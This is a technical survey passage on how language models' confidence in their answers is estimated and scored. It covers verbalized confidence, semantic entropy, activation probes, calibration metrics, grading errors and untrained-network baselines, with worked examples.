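Verbalized confidence is the model's own statement of how likely its answer is to be right, given as a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". A user can get it by asking, without special access to the model. Researchers usually ask for a fixed format. In one prompt, for example, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) asks for a short analysis and then a percentage after a set label, so that a program can extract the percentage.

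A model's stated confidence is generated text, so a model can state 85% for an answer whose tokens have a probability of 60%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The paper tests the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model got 6.6% right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 66.1 percentage points. In 15% of attempts it gave no usable number. Leaving those attempts out could distort the result if the model tends to skip the number when it is unsure.

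A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative on unknown questions. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), most of the 11 models stated lower confidence on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. But the lower confidence can still be far too high, like the 85% for Torv's birth year. Fine-tuning can improve the calibration of stated confidence.

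### Agreement among samples

A model with no information about Torv may give a different year each time someone asks. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

They sample ten answers to a question, with some randomness. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "1921" and "Niels Torv was born in 1921" therefore belong to one group. The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups:

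SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question and c is a group of answers with the same meaning. P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the groups add up to one. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

If six of ten samples give 1921, two give 1912, and the other two give 1908 and 1934, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Entropy can rank answers, but it can't be compared directly with accuracy because it is not a probability. The share of samples that agree with the answer, here 60% for 1921, can be compared with accuracy, and a theory of semantic calibration predicts when the two should match.

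Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the passages that came with some of them, so that the models would make more mistakes. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for predicting errors, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

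Grouping sampled answers by meaning can go wrong. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

A more serious failure occurs when a model repeats the same wrong answer. If all ten samples give 1921, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when all ten give Bohr's real birth year. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, found a large effect of this kind. With Qwen3.5-9B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.917 on TriviaQA, where the model answered 71% of questions correctly from memory. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.758 when the model answered from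 memory and only 0.561 when the prompt included a supporting passage. They explain that a model's samples can agree because it is consistently wrong.

Agreement also depends on the question. *Why Don't You Know?* compares 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. As with the primes below ten, a model that can give several right answers may alternate between them, which raises semantic entropy even though the model has the relevant knowledge. On the vague questions, models almost never asked for clarification. They consistently answered one interpretation, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they had got wrong. All 16 methods, including token probability and verbalized confidence, did worse on average when multi-answer or vague questions were involved.

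### Classifiers on internal activations

The probes from the question-design experiments can also produce a confidence. A researcher collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and records its activations at one layer and one token as a list of numbers h. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b so that

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes as close as possible to the outcomes, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. After training, a probe costs less than generating one token.

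Xi and colleagues trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using Qwen3-14B's activations from the point between its reasoning and its answer. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.015 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.014 on questions about less common entities, and 0.075 on SimpleQA, where the model's stated confidence had an error of 0.661. But a probe can be nearly calibrated on SimpleQA by giving almost every answer a low confidence, because most of the answers there are wrong. For a second model, Ministral 3 8B, the probe only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.628.

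The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. When some of a model's answers to a question were right and others wrong, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was about 0.65, and choosing the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as a majority vote. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, much like those of P(IK).

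The evidence on unfamiliar questions is mixed. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the activation classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. They used the model's final layer and a few hundred training questions. Xi and colleagues used far more questions and found that middle layers transferred best, which may explain the difference in results. Liu and colleagues built a detector that combined activations with token probabilities and attention patterns. They trained it on questions that require several steps and tested it on simpler ones. It had an AUROC of 0.924 on the rare facts in PopQA, compared with 0.876 for semantic entropy, but semantic entropy did better on TriviaQA. Without passages in the prompt, the detector's leads on new datasets were not statistically significant.

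All these tests used questions about real people and things. A probe trained only on such questions may classify Torv as an obscure real person, or fail to distinguish Torv from Bohr.

### Why a likely question is not a known one

The probability a model assigns to a question can serve as a measure of confidence without looking at the answer. If the question resembles the training data, the model may have learned the answer. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) uses this measure as a baseline and states that it assumes an imaginary training set containing every possible question with a faithful answer. Real training data fall far short of that assumption.

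The probability of a question and its answer together is P(question) × P(answer | question). The first factor depends on grammar, spelling and how common the subject is, and it does not limit the second. For example, the misspelled question about Rwanda's capital is easy to answer even though its text is unlikely. The question about Torv is ordinary text, but it has no answer.

Chen and colleagues tested how well a question's perplexity predicts whether a model can answer it, and found average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.58. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression*, the 7B and 70B base versions of Llama 2 had almost identical perplexities on the same prompts, although the larger model can answer many more questions.

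The probability a model assigns to its output becomes less informative on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the perplexity of summaries from a model trained on BBC articles could identify articles from other sources. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.424, worse than chance, because their summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the BBC ones. Low perplexity also became a weaker sign of quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat conversations.

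Ren and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs much better by measuring how far the model's activations were from those for its training articles, relative to their distance from those for general web text. This method had an AUROC of 0.828 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.999 for chats. But among BBC articles, the distance was almost uncorrelated with summary quality (0.015). Distance can therefore identify unusual inputs that call for caution, but it doesn't show that the output for a familiar input is right. Across all the articles, combining distance with perplexity predicted quality better than either alone.

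### One answer or the whole question

The methods also estimate different things. Token probability and P(True) concern one particular answer, while P(IK) and semantic entropy concern the question. This matters when a model answers the same question correctly only some of the time. One model that Farquhar and colleagues studied sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D. The ideal confidence is 100% in the first answer and 0% in the second, but the chance that the model will answer the question correctly lies in between.

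Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these targets response calibration and capability calibration. For capability, the target is μ, the share of correct answers if the model answered the same question endlessly. If s is the confidence, the two squared errors are related by

(s − μ)² = E[(s − correct)²] − μ(1 − μ)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over the model's answers. If μ is 60% and the confidence is also 60%, the capability error is zero, but the average response error is 0.24. That 0.24 comes entirely from the randomness of the answers. For Torv's birth year, μ is zero and the two targets are the same.

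Capability is more useful for deciding in advance how many attempts to sample. If μ is 60%, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. Knowing only that one attempt failed would not be enough to calculate this. Response calibration is the better target for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given.

Yang, Wu and colleagues estimated μ from 100 answers per question and compared several methods on a verified version of SimpleQA. With Qwen3-8B, random confidences had a Brier score of 0.311. Verbalized confidence scored 0.467 and the probability of "Yes" scored 0.601, both worse than random, while a probe scored 0.031. Much of the probe's advantage came from its labeled training data. When the researchers used labeled questions to map verbalized confidence and the probability of "Yes" onto observed accuracy, the Brier scores fell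 to 0.027 and 0.028, slightly better than the probe's. Such labels may not exist for a new kind of question.

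## Scoring the confidence

After grading the answers, researchers summarize how well the model's confidence in each one matches its correctness. The common scores measure different things, and a made-up test of 100 free-response questions, 60 familiar and 40 unknown, shows how much their results can differ. Models A, B and C give the same answers. They get 54 of the familiar questions right and none of the unknown ones, so each has an accuracy of 54%. Model A always gives 90% confidence, and Model B always gives 54%. Model C gives 90% on the familiar questions and 10% on the unknown ones.

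| Question | Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At which levels of confidence is the model off? | Reliability diagram | One point, far below the diagonal | One point, on the diagonal | Two points, on or near the diagonal |
| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| How far is confidence from the outcome of each answer? | Brier score | 0.378 | 0.248 | 0.058 |
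| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.935 |
| How accurate are the 60 most confident answers? | Accuracy-coverage curve, at 60% | 54% | 54% | 90% |

Only Model C's confidence would help a user spot wrong answers, but Model B has the best ECE.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Model A has a single point, at 90% confidence and 54% accuracy. Model C has one point on the diagonal, at 90%, and one slightly below it, at 10% confidence and 0% accuracy.

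Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Model A's ECE is |0.54 − 0.90| = 0.36, and Model B's is |0.54 − 0.54| = 0. Model C's is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.10| = 0.04. Because ECE drops the sign of each gap, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus average accuracy.

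Model B's confidence is 36 points too low on the familiar questions and 54 points too high on the unknown ones. These errors cancel because all the answers are in one bin. Any model can get a good ECE by attaching its average accuracy to every answer.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured a real image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that one number as its confidence on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below the 0.026 from temperature scaling, a standard correction. But the Brier score, calculated over all the image classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Many influential papers report mainly accuracy and ECE, neither of which would have revealed the substitution.

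Some language models state nearly the same confidence for every answer, even when nothing forces them to. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well models judge an author's age. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, so it contained almost no information about which answers were right.

### The Brier score

The Brier score compares each confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

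Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

- Model A: (54 × 0.10² + 46 × 0.90²) / 100 = 0.378
- Model B: (54 × 0.46² + 46 × 0.54²) / 100 = 0.248
- Model C: (54 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90² + 40 × 0.10²) / 100 = 0.058

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A model that can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones would therefore do worse if it switched to Model B's constant 54%.

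In the same formula, the first term measures miscalibration and the second measures the uncertainty left among answers with the same confidence. Model A's score is 0.130 + 0.248, Model B's is 0 + 0.248, and Model C's is 0.004 + 0.054. Model C's second term is smaller because it separates the questions into a group it nearly always gets right and a group it always gets wrong.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.048, better than Model C, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Very low accuracy can also make the score look good. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.419, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives 44% confidence would get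 almost the same results, an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.196.

### AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve

AUROC is the average score over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. The example has 54 × 46 = 2,484 pairs. For Models A and B, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. For Model C, the right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 40 = 2,160 pairs and the other 324 are ties, so AUROC is (2,160 + 162) / 2,484 = 0.935.

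AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model C halved its confidences to 45% and 5%, its AUROC would stay at 0.935, but its ECE would rise to 0.29.

The accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions answered. Model C's accuracy is 90% at 60% coverage. At 80% coverage, it also answers 20 unknown questions, and accuracy falls to 54/80, or 67.5%. At full coverage, it is 54%. The curves for Models A and B are flat at 54% because their confidence gives no basis for choosing which questions to answer.

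Some papers instead plot the error rate among answered questions, which they call risk. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained a small language model on the past successes and failures of eight models. With risk limited to 5%, the small model's confidence gave 30% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

The curve also doesn't reflect the actual confidence values, which matter once someone sets a threshold. If the models answer only when their confidence is at least 80%, Model A answers every question and gets 54% right, Model B answers none, and Model C answers the 60 familiar questions and gets 90% right.

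### How the mix of questions changes the scores

Researchers choose how many unknown questions to include in a test, and that number affects every score. This table shows the same three models on different sets of questions. Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 familiar, 40 unknown | 0.36 / 0.378 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.248 / 0.5 | 0.04 / 0.058 / 0.935 |
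| 90 familiar, 10 unknown | 0.09 / 0.162 / 0.5 | 0.27 / 0.227 / 0.5 | 0.01 / 0.082 / 0.763 |
| Familiar only | 0 / 0.090 / 0.5 | 0.36 / 0.220 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.090 / 0.5 |
| Unknown only | 0.90 / 0.810 / none | 0.54 / 0.292 / none | 0.10 / 0.010 / none |

Increasing the number of familiar questions from 60 to 90, without changing the models, moves Model A ahead of Model B on both ECE and the Brier score. It also improves Model C's ECE but worsens its Brier score and AUROC.

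Reports should give results for familiar and unknown questions separately, so that readers can work out the average confidence, accuracy and Brier score for any mix of the two. On questions that the model always gets wrong, AUROC is undefined, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones, and the Brier score is the average squared confidence. A model that gives 30% confidence to every answer about invented people scores 0.09, which sounds good even though the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Average confidence is easier to interpret on these questions.

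Scoring each group of questions separately also shows where discrimination comes from. Model C's AUROC is 0.935 on the full test but only 0.5 among the familiar questions, so its confidence doesn't help find the six mistakes there. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models, which tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Fame and confidence had a correlation of 0.31 across all questions, but essentially none among the obscure subjects. Within that group, models were slightly more confident when they had known the fact beforehand, though this explained only about 2% of the variation.

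### Bins and small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured ECE above zero. If a bin contains 20 answers with 70% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average, by chance alone. With 500 answers, the average difference is 1.6 points. ECE counts deviations in both directions as errors, so these deviations don't cancel across bins.

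In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of an image classifier. With the common choice of 15 equal-width bins, samples of 200 answers systematically gave a large ECE. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates. The best number of bins grows with the sample, because more bins show finer detail but leave fewer answers in each.

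The number of bins can change a study's conclusions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image models after temperature scaling and found that the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Large calibration errors are less sensitive to this choice. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins.

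Models tend to give round numbers when stating their confidence, which also complicates scoring. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Most equal-width bins are then nearly empty, so it is clearer to plot each common value as its own point, with the number of answers beside it. Confidences given on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

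Small samples make accuracy uncertain too. With 54 right answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 44% to 64%, so Model B's ECE of exactly zero is partly luck. If a model gets none of 40 obscure facts right, its true accuracy on such facts could still be as high as 7%. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of any of these scores by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the score each time, as Dai and Wang did with 10,000 resamples.

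### Grading errors

All these scores assume that the grades are correct. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects five of Model C's 54 right answers. The model's accuracy on the familiar questions then appears to be 82% instead of 90%, its ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and its AUROC falls from 0.935 to 0.892. The study of Arabic Wikipedia facts showed that a grading error rate of 5% is not unusual. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used 100 trivia questions, and correcting the grades restored four right answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. The paper also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed.

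Random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favor any particular confidence method. Errors related to confidence are worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed this with eight confidence methods and seven ways of grading. Long answers have low token probabilities, and graders that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer tend to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right. Token probability then seems to predict errors when it partly predicts length. With this grading, answer length alone did about as well as real confidence methods, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

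Language models were the most reliable graders when checked against human judgments of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking them by hand on each new task, and warn against using the same model to grade answers and to produce the confidence estimates. The choice of grader can even determine which method ranks first. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that someone could improve a chosen method's ranking just by picking a suitable grader.

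### Counting abstentions

Leaving abstentions out of the scoring rewards models that avoid hard questions. A model that answers one question correctly with 100% confidence and declines the other 99 would have a perfect ECE and Brier score. Counting each abstention as a wrong answer with 0% confidence doesn't help, because this adds no error to either score.

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al.) instead counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This is reasonable for a question with four options, but not every refusal expresses doubt. Most refusals came on questions asking for a specific word from a well-known text, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

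Free-response questions have no natural guessing rate, so it is better to report coverage (the share of questions the model answered) and accuracy on the answered questions, separately for familiar and unknown questions, and to compare models at the same coverage. To measure confidence itself, researchers can also ask the model for a best guess after each abstention.

### Constant, chance and shuffled confidences

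A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy a, and has an expected Brier score of a(1 − a). With an accuracy of 54% this is 0.248, so Model C is far better than the baseline and Model A is worse. But with an accuracy of 10% the baseline is 0.09, so a Brier score of 0.12 would be poor.

The baseline also depends on which questions the average comes from. Model B's 54% requires knowing accuracy on the whole test, including the unknown questions. Someone who had measured accuracy only on familiar questions would have used 90%, as Model A does. Studies of unfamiliar questions should therefore include one baseline that uses only earlier questions and another that uses accuracy on the new ones.

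For multiple-choice questions, a second baseline is random guessing. With four options, a random guess stated with 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench did worse than this. Doing better is not very impressive, since a model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.16 by always stating 80% confidence. The 0.1875 baseline doesn't apply to free-response questions, where a blind guess is almost always wrong.

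Randomly shuffling a model's confidences among its answers shows how much its scores depend on which answer gets which confidence. The shuffle keeps average confidence the same but removes any link between confidence and correctness. Model C's expected Brier score rises from 0.058 to 0.404 and its AUROC falls to 0.5, while the scores for Models A and B don't change. Shuffling only within the familiar and unknown groups leaves Model C's scores the same, because its confidence depends only on the group.

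### A predictor that sees only the question

Model C's lower confidence on the unknown questions may have depended on whether it had learned the answers, or only on the obscure names in the questions. Its scores would be the same either way. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare the AUROC of the model's confidence with that of a text-only classifier, like those used to find cues in the wording of questions. If the two AUROCs are equal, the confidence may only reflect how hard the questions look.

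Such a classifier can use a question's type as well as its subject, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time. When Seo and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, the AUROC of their text-only classifier fell from about 0.7 to 0.55. The AUROC of a probe on Llama 3 8B's activations fell less, from 0.81 to 0.73, so more of the probe's remaining performance came from information about the model.

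Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) ran a stricter comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations as it processed the question, and others on Qwen's and Gemma's activations for the same question. If a model's activations contain information about its own knowledge that other models' activations lack, the probe trained on its own activations should predict more accurately. They tested this for each model on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

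On the full tests, the model's own probe was generally no better than the best probe on another model, though Gemma's own probe had a small lead on factual questions. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that predicted whether Qwen would answer a factual question correctly would usually be right about Llama too.

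Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, typically 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA in a follow-up that added a 32B model. It appeared from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onward, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a fact from memory. The advantage did not appear in mathematics, probably because difficulty there depends mostly on the problem itself.

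Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. On these questions, any sign that the other model knows the answer is misleading, which puts that model's probe at a disadvantage. Still, the results suggest that models have some information about their own factual knowledge, and that most of what a probe detects on an ordinary test can be detected without that information.

*Generalized Correctness Models* reached a more negative conclusion with larger models. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B, with the same training, predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a constant baseline that always predicts success would have done just as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, and predictions like these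 need to be checked against the constant baseline.

Other tasks provide better evidence of self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it after training on the same examples. Binder and colleagues counted a prediction method as a failure if it couldn't beat always guessing the most common reply. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models predicted what they would write, not whether it would be right.

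A predictor given only the question can't distinguish between two answers to it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this limitation to test models that run text through the same layers several times. Across questions, visible features of the text predicted correctness about as well as the models' activations did. For two answers to the same question, the activations still carried some information about which was right.

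## Comparing with an untrained network

A text-only predictor shows how much of a model's confidence could come from the wording of the question. An untrained network is a more extreme baseline. Its weights are still at their random starting values, so they contain no information about the answer to any question. If its answers get high confidence, the cause must be the architecture, the scale of the outputs or the code that turns outputs into a confidence.

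Researchers create this baseline by giving a copy of the model new random weights and running the same questions through the same scoring code. They need several copies because each set of weights behaves differently.

### Bias and confidence

An untrained network can be biased, meaning that it favors the same output for almost every input. It can also be confident, meaning that it gives its favored output a high probability. A network can have either property without the other.

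Suppose an untrained network assigns logits of 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 to the four options of an exam question. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 39%, 26%, 19% and 16%. Multiplying all four logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order, so the network still picks the first option. If each option is correct equally often, the network is right 25% of the time by chance.

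| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% | 25% | 3 points | 0.189 |
| 1 | 39% | 25% | 14 points | 0.207 |
| 4 | 78% | 25% | 53 points | 0.463 |

The overconfidence comes only from the scale of the outputs. As the multiplier approaches zero, confidence approaches 25% and the overconfidence disappears.

Bias doesn't depend on this scale, so counting which outputs a network picks doesn't reveal its confidence. A network that picks the first option on every question with 26% confidence is completely biased but almost perfectly calibrated. If a network instead picks each option equally often, always with 78% confidence, it has no bias but is overconfident by 53 points.

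### Initial guessing bias

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) studied the first of these properties in *Initial Guessing Bias*. They ran photographs of dogs and cats through untrained two-layer image networks. One design usually assigned about half of the photographs to each class. A second design most often assigned all of them to a single class. It used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. The favored class depended on the random weights, so across many networks each class was favored equally often.

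The bias arises because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is above zero. The next layer's random weights turn this average into a fixed offset for each class, which is the same for every photograph. If the offsets are large compared with the variation between photographs, one class almost always wins. Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

γ = (variance of the offsets) / (variance of an output across inputs)

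In their theory of very wide networks with two classes, when γ is 0.01, about two thirds of networks assign between 46% and 54% of inputs to the first class. When γ is 1, every split is equally likely. When γ is 100, about 84% of networks assign at least 97% of inputs to one class. Multiplying the outputs by four raises confidence but leaves γ and the split unchanged, because both variances are multiplied by 16.

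They prove that a network with one wide hidden layer has the bias exactly when the average output of its hidden units is not zero. Shifting ReLU downward can therefore remove it. Max pooling can cause the bias, and so can using inputs between 0 and 1 instead of centering them on zero. Extra layers strengthen an existing bias but don't create one.

The bias also limits accuracy. If a test has equally many examples of each of N classes, accuracy is at most 1 − (the most-guessed class's share of guesses − 1/N). A network that assigns 90% of inputs to one of two classes can therefore be right at most 60% of the time. Training has to reduce the bias before the network can do better, and in the experiments this took longer when the initial bias was stronger.

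*Where You Place the Norm Matters*, a follow-up by Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), examines normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, often after subtracting their average. In networks with ReLU, normalizing after the activation function led to a nearly even split between classes. Normalizing before it often left the bias in place or strengthened it, depending on the type of normalization and the number of layers. This makes sense for batch normalization, which subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs. Doing so after ReLU removes the positive average that causes the bias.

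They suggest that these results also help explain differences between language model designs, but that is less certain. Their theory concerns normalization before or after the activation function, whereas "pre-norm" and "post-norm" in a transformer, the architecture of most language models, usually mean normalization before or after a whole block of operations.

### Favorite tokens in untrained transformers

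In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar bias in untrained transformers. They fed each model thousands of random token sequences and recorded which token it ranked most likely to come next. The table shows how often each model's most common top choice was ranked first, for two sets of random weights per model and sequences of 64 to 1,024 tokens.

| Untrained model | Width of its layers | Share of sequences with the same top token |
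|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 2,048 | 3.95% to 10.20% |
| Small GPT-2 | 768 | 2.60% to 6.75% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 768 | 0.06% to 0.09% |

The 10.20% figure is for the longest sequences. With sequences of 64 tokens, the same network's most common top prediction accounted for 5.20% of cases. The large GPT-2's other set of random weights produced a different most common top prediction.

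The small LLaMA-2 barely shows the preference, although Li and colleagues describe it as consistent across architectures. A program that picked tokens completely at random 10,000 times would usually pick its most common token four or five times (0.04% to 0.05%), which is not far below LLaMA-2's 0.06%.

Their explanation also starts with the activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose average output is also above zero. This pushes the internal vectors for unrelated inputs toward a shared direction. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a simplified network with ReLU, the similarity between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 (1/π) after one layer and 0.49 after two. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, it stays at 0.

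Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, makes the effect stronger. In an untrained network it roughly averages the vectors of all the tokens so far. The differences between the vectors tend to cancel out, while the shared direction remains. If one simplified ReLU layer comes first, the similarity between two sequences of T tokens becomes

T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. In more realistic networks with 12 layers, the similarity was close to 0 with attention alone, 0.25 with only the layers that contain the activation function, and 0.46 with both. The favorite token is usually the one whose output weights best match the shared direction. This rule identified the favorite in 76% of cases across 100 untrained networks.

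The same explanation probably applies to LLaMA-2. Its layers multiply each activation by a second value, which is negative as often as positive in an untrained network, so the product averages zero, as with tanh.

According to the abstract, some tokens have probabilities "orders of magnitude larger" than others. But the experiments measure how often a token ranks first, not how much probability it gets. A token can rank first in every sequence with a probability of 0.003% if every other token has about 0.002%.

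Li and colleagues also found that a trace of the initial pattern survives training. After Code Llama had been trained on 500 billion further tokens, they could still link it to Llama 2 7B, the model it came from, by comparing activations on random inputs. This helps trace a model's origin, but the correlations are small and are not evidence that any initial overconfidence survives.

### How much probability the favorite token gets

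Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, provide a way to estimate these probabilities. They treat an untrained model's logits as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, a token with logit z has a probability of about

p ≈ (1/V) × exp(z − s²/2)

The expected loss on each token of real text is then ln V + s²/2. The first term is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, and the second is the extra loss from random differences between the logits.

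Li and colleagues drew their initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, which makes s² about 0.0004 times the width of the final layer, or 0.82 for the 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2. The largest of 50,000 logits is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top token's probability would be about 0.06%. That is 30 times the uniform probability of 0.002%, but still very low. In a network six times as wide, with weights of the same size, it would be only about 2%.

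The two small models have the same width, so s² is about 0.31 for both, and their top tokens would get probabilities of 0.02% to 0.03%. Yet GPT-2 repeats its most common top token dozens of times as often as LLaMA-2 does. The models therefore differ in bias, with almost the same confidence.

Extra layers can strengthen a bias, but they don't change s² in most modern transformers, which normalize their final vector before computing the logits. Some newer initialization methods make s² smaller as networks get wider. In one example from Schaeffer and Koyejo, it falls from 0.1 at a width of 256 to 0.006 at 4,096. Developers can also set the output weights to zero, which makes the first predictions exactly uniform.

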